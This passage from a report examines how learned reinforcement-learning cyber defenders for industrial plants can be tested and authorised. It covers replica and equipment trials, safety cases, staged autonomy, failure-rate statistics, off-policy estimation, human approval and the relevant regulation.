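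Earlier experiments on emulated networks were smaller. Nyberg and colleagues found a handful, all with fewer than ten hosts. Iturbe and colleagues trained defenders directly on four virtual machines and a digital measurement system, with 13 types of action but no simulated users. Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer also used four hosts, and Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant applied a similar method to an aircraft scenario with IT and OT. Anh Tuan Le and colleagues used five hosts. These experiments show that learned defenders can run on real software, but most of their designs assume a fixed network. Tests without users also cannot measure how a defender copes with the false alerts that users cause.

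### Trials on physical equipment

The published work closest to a trial on industrial equipment comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British military research programme that ran from 2022 to 2025. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes a project to install a team of learned defenders on a stand-in for the Royal Navy's platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. The engineering company BMT led the work with the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. BMT's *IPMSRL* describes a simulator for training defenders of such systems.

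A few months later, Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) announced a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system. The announcement gives no attack success rate, number of false responses or comparison with a simple rule. It is evidence that engineers could connect a defender to this kind of system, but not that the defender protected it well.

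The programme also put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system. The newsletter reports that the first field trials successfully integrated the agent's responses, but again gives no scores. In an earlier laboratory trial, the agent faced a real attack on a testbed with a robot, sensors, servers and laptops. Its developers described responses at three stages, such as blocking a connection during a password-guessing attack, and judged all three suitable, but three responses are too few to estimate an error rate.

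The defence company QinetiQ ran the programme's independent evaluations, which included moving agents from a simulator to a virtual cyber range. Its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) presents the evaluation process as a milestone towards deployment. The tests revealed configuration differences between the simulated and more realistic environments, and QinetiQ suggests that more varied training could make agents more robust. This is consistent with the results from the Swedish cyber range, where small configuration errors left the defender unable to see or the attacker unable to attack.

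There appears to be no published trial of a learned defender at a working power station, water plant or railway. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes the American research programme that helped fund the water-tank study. The programme has promised public datasets for measuring defenders, which would make results from different replicas easier to compare.

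A test on spare industrial equipment should concentrate on what containers cannot reproduce. The tester can begin with no attacker and trigger each of the defender's actions by hand while the process runs, with engineers ready to stop the test. For each action, the record should show:

- how long the controller takes to restart, and what its valves, pumps or motors do in the meantime;
- whether operator screens and neighbouring controllers reconnect after a reset changes an address or password;
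- how long operators lose their view of the process, and whether any alarms go missing;
- how far pressure, level or temperature moves from its normal range;
- whether staff can cancel the action or restore the previous settings by hand.

These measurements can replace the guessed penalties and instant resets in the simulator. If a reset stops the process for four minutes instead of one step, the policy needs to be retrained, then tested again on the replica, before the defender is allowed to act on the equipment by itself.

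## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

After the tests on replicas and spare equipment, someone at the plant has to decide whether the defender may act on the live network. A safety case sets out the reasoning for such a decision, and operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. Each one contains a claim about what the system will and will not do, an argument for the claim, the evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions under which the case lapses.

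The claim has to be specific, because no test could confirm that "the defender is safe". Ghanem recommends a catalogue that lists each permitted action with its targets, side effects, approver, maximum duration and method of reversal. An entry could permit extra logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes, but "block suspicious traffic" would be too vague without the protocol, machines, duration and approver.

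### A short safety case

Suppose a water company wants a defender to isolate office computers but never to touch controllers. The claim might be:

*From January to June 2027, version 3 of the defender may cut any of 40 listed office computers off from the network for up to 30 minutes. It will not interrupt the water supply, it will isolate a computer wrongly less than once a week, and it will reduce the harm from intrusions.*

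| Step in the argument | Evidence required | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| The defender cannot reach the controllers | Its account has no rights on the control network, and a firewall blocks the forbidden commands that testers send | The site can obtain this before deployment |
| The plant can run without any of the listed computers | Engineers disconnect each one during planned maintenance | The site can obtain this before deployment |
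| Wrongful isolations are rare | Shadow operation at this site | **Missing.** False alerts led to costly outages in the Swedish cyber range |
| Isolation does more good than harm | Tests on a replica against current attackers | **Weak.** In the same cyber range, the result depended on the attacker |
| Staff can reconnect a computer within five minutes at any hour | Timed drills, including at night | The site can obtain this before deployment |
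| All this stays true for six months | Tests with scheduled changes to the network | **Missing.** No published test covers this |

The first two steps protect the water supply even if the policy behaves badly, which is why the claim excludes controllers. Evidence is still missing on whether the defender is useful and how much it disrupts the office. The case currently supports shadow operation but not automatic isolation.

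The case should lapse on its end date, or earlier if:

- the developer retrains the policy or changes its software;
- the site changes its detection rules, its network layout or the list of computers;
- the rate of alerts moves outside the range seen in testing;
- the defender isolates a computer that was not on the list, or staff fail a drill;
- attackers start using a technique that the tests did not cover.

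### Four stages of authority

A site can collect the missing evidence in stages, giving the defender more authority at each one. The table shows these stages for the office computers.

| Stage | Entry conditions | What it can reveal | What triggers a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Good results on the replica; a data feed that cannot carry commands | Wrong recommendations, missing data, alerts unlike those in training | Inputs fail or recommendations are too often wrong; return to the replica |
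| Actions approved by a person | A wrong-recommendation rate below the agreed limit; staff who can judge a recommendation in time | The effects of approved actions, the delay, and how carefully staff check | An approved action causes an outage, or staff approve deliberately bad recommendations |
| Limited automatic actions | Measured effects for each action; time limits; a tested off switch | Behaviour at night and during bursts of alerts, when nobody checks first | An action outside the list, an effect on the plant, or too many wrongful isolations |
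| Wider authority | A new safety case for each added action or group of machines | Interactions between actions, and rarer failures | Any breach of the new case; withdraw the added authority |

Ghanem similarly proposes automating passive, reversible steps first, such as temporary extra logging, and isolation later. In his simulation, the learned defender sent analysts 11 harmless events a day, compared with 22 for the rule-based defence. Analysts could check 11 a day, but they may stop checking carefully if nearly all the recommendations look reasonable. Evaluators could measure this by planting a few bad recommendations in the queue.

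Results from the approval stage favour the defender because they include only the effects of actions that staff approved. The rejected actions might have caused the worst outages. Before the defender is allowed to act automatically, testers should run a sample of the rejected actions on the replica.

CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which they revert to non-AI systems, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. A plant therefore has to maintain its old playbook and keep practising it so that staff can revert to it when needed.

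### What shadow operation can count

In shadow operation, the defender receives live data and recommends actions but cannot carry them out. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. Such a one-way link suits shadow operation well.

If the defender recommends isolating an office computer and staff find that an engineer was moving files, the recommendation counts as wrong. Staff need to investigate without treating the recommendation itself as evidence. They should count incidents rather than messages, because a defender that repeats its recommendation every 30 seconds for 20 minutes sends 40 messages about an action it would have taken once.

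Now suppose there was an intruder, and staff isolated the computer at 11:00. The log shows that the defender would have acted at 10:00, but not whether this would have stopped the intruder, who might already have had a second computer to work from. Everything recorded after 10:00 follows from what the staff did, so the defender's later recommendations are for a network that its own action would have changed.

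Some faults appear only when the defender acts. For example, an isolated computer may stop sending logs, and a policy that treats missing logs as a sign of attack might then isolate its neighbours. Shadow operation would never reveal this chain of errors, but carrying out the recommended actions on a replica might.

Real intrusions are also too rare for operators to estimate what share the defender would catch. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. At a site with two intrusions a year, one wrong recommendation a week would mean at least 26 wrong recommendations for every right one. Operators can get more positive cases by staging attacks during shadow operation, as long as the people judging the recommendations do not know when the attacks will happen.

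### The rule of three

A period without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each of n independent trials has a chance p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

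p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The same reasoning applies to time. If wrongful resets happen independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T. Showing that a defender makes fewer than one wrongful reset a year therefore takes about three site-years without a wrongful reset, where a site-year is one site observed for one year. The requirement rises to 4.7 site-years if one wrongful reset occurs during observation, and to 6.3 if two occur.

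A good defender can easily fail such a test. A defender that makes one wrongful reset every two years on average has only a 22% chance of completing three years without any. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer. For the weekly limit in the example safety case, either three weeks with no wrongful isolations or 12 weeks with at most six would be enough.

Frequent retraining undermines this kind of evidence. If the developer replaces the policy every three months, a single site runs each version for at most that long, and three months without an incident shows only that the incident rate is below 12 a year. The operator can use results from older versions only by arguing that the new version behaves like them.

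Operating a defender long enough to show that the most serious failures are sufficiently rare is impractical. Showing that it shuts down the water supply less than once a century, for example, would take 300 site-years without a failure. Protection against these failures therefore has to come from permissions, hardwired safety systems and a shield that blocks forbidden actions.

### When sites can share their evidence

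Twelve sites can collect three site-years of data in three months. Pooling the data is reasonable if the sites run the same version of the agent with the same settings, have similar equipment and staff routines, and record failures in the same way. Someone should check these conditions before seeing the results, because it is tempting to leave out a site with poor results afterwards.

Even then, the bound applies to the average across sites. If 12 sites have no wrongful resets in three months, the combined rate is below about 12 a year, or one per site. But one site with an unusual backup system could account for all 12, and it would still have a 5% chance of going three months without one. An operator who needs assurance about a particular plant has to observe that plant or explain why it resembles the others.

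The sites may not be independent, because a faulty update from a shared supplier could trigger wrongful resets at all of them on the same day. A test from January to March would also miss anything that happens only in December. An intruder who learns how to trigger a reset can do it at every site, and years of operation without such an attack provide no evidence about how often it would work.

### Estimating a return from logged decisions

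A log of past decisions can also give an estimate of how well a new policy would have done. The method is importance sampling, the same correction used for rare events. It gives more weight to logged episodes in which staff acted as the new policy probably would have:

estimated return = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · Gᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the return of episode i, and its weight wᵢ is a product of ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that staff would take it. Both probabilities depend on everything observed up to that step.

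The weights vary more widely as episodes get longer. If the new policy is 10% more likely than staff to take each action in a 100-step episode, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A single episode like this can determine the estimate.

Most episodes would also contain ratios below 1. Suppose staff choose between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new policy chooses the first action 55% or 80% of the time. For each case, the table uses the standard approximation n / E[w²] to show how many episodes run under the new policy would be as informative as 1,000 logged ones.

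| Length of episode | New policy chooses it 55% of the time | New policy chooses it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 905 | 46 |
| 100 steps | 370 | Less than 1 |
| 240 steps (two hours) | 92 | Less than 1 |
| 2,880 steps (one day) | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Estimating an agent's performance from logs of staff actions works for short sequences and for policies that resemble current practice. It cannot evaluate an action that staff never took, because the log has no examples of its results. Information missing from the log also biases the estimate. If analysts isolate a computer only after a phone call confirms an intrusion, but the log omits the call, logged isolations will look very successful. The estimate would then be too high for an agent that isolates computers without calling anyone.

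Building a model of the network from the log avoids the huge weights but brings back simulator error. For a plant, logged data are most useful for checking single decisions, such as whether to isolate a computer after a particular pattern of alerts.

### Acting at once or asking first

The case for automatic response is that attacks can move faster than people can respond. Hicks and colleagues see agents that can respond immediately as key to countering cyber threats. In Booz Allen's laboratory tests, AI models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Ghanem's simulated defender took 51 minutes on average to detect an attack and 90 to contain it, so an attack as fast as Booz Allen's could be over before the defender reacted. A small water company may also have nobody on duty overnight to approve a response.

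Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has a blueprint for a "machine-speed cyber defence" programme called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that its AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable, explainable AI among the programme's remaining requirements.

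The case for human approval comes from the same organisation, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. In September 2026 it published *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

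Chismon leaves room for some automation, and his post offers five factors for judging its risk: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office computer for 30 minutes has limited reach and is easy to reverse. Resetting a controller affects something critical, and nobody can undo a reset that has already stopped a pump. But Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and that organisations should not rely on agentic defence yet.

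Reversibility matters a great deal in a simple calculation of when to block a computer. At the Swedish cyber range's costs, blocking an office computer is worthwhile when the chance of an intrusion is above 36%. How long a person takes to review the block does not change this threshold, because a needless block and an unblocked intrusion both cost more the longer they last.

Now suppose the action is a reset, and that a wrongful one costs 100 points that nobody can recover. If a person needs d steps to reach the right decision and an intrusion costs 7 points per step in the meantime, resetting at once is better when

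7pd > 100(1 − p)

The threshold is 42% if approval takes ten minutes (20 steps) and 88% if it takes one minute. For irreversible actions, faster approval can therefore provide much of the expected benefit of automation. These figures leave out the attacker's spread to other machines, which would lower both thresholds.

Human approval improves safety only if operators assess each recommendation themselves. When the drone intrusion detector was wrong, people often abandoned a correct first judgement, and explanations made this worse. A tired operator who accepts every recommendation delays the response without making it safer. On current evidence, the best arrangement is probably to let the defender take brief, reversible actions on office computers once it has performed well enough in shadow operation, and to require human approval for anything that could affect the physical process.

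### Official guidance

Official guidance is mostly consistent with this division. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), New Zealand's edition of joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries, advises requiring human approval "where the cost of error is high, such as system resets", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. According to CyberScoop, the guidance says that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The document mainly concerns agents based on language models in IT environments, so it applies to a learned defender in a plant only by analogy.

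In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommended starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It also recommended human approval for high-impact actions and a way to interrupt the agent.

CISA's guidance is the most relevant to plants because it covers OT and includes reinforcement learning in its definition of machine learning. It recommends that operators test on dedicated infrastructure first, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. It also recommends logging the AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. But it notes that current international AI standards mainly address IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require. Ghanem likewise describes assurance as unresolved. An operator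 can follow all of this guidance and still lack an accepted test for certifying a learned defender.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's draft guidelines take the same position, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

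The exclusion clearly covers a system that only raises alerts. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a tool that monitors a power grid's communication networks, warns security staff, and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. A defender that can reset a controller is quite different, even if its only purpose is cybersecurity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, complicates the question by defining a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Wrongly resetting a controller could do that. The recital points towards exclusion, but recitals only guide interpretation and cannot override a law's articles. The high-risk rules probably do not cover a defender confined to office computers, but they may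 cover one that acts on controllers, so its operator should seek a written view from the regulator.

The same regulation postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the infrastructure above, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. High-risk systems in service by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that retrains its defender every quarter would need to find out whether retraining counts as such a change.
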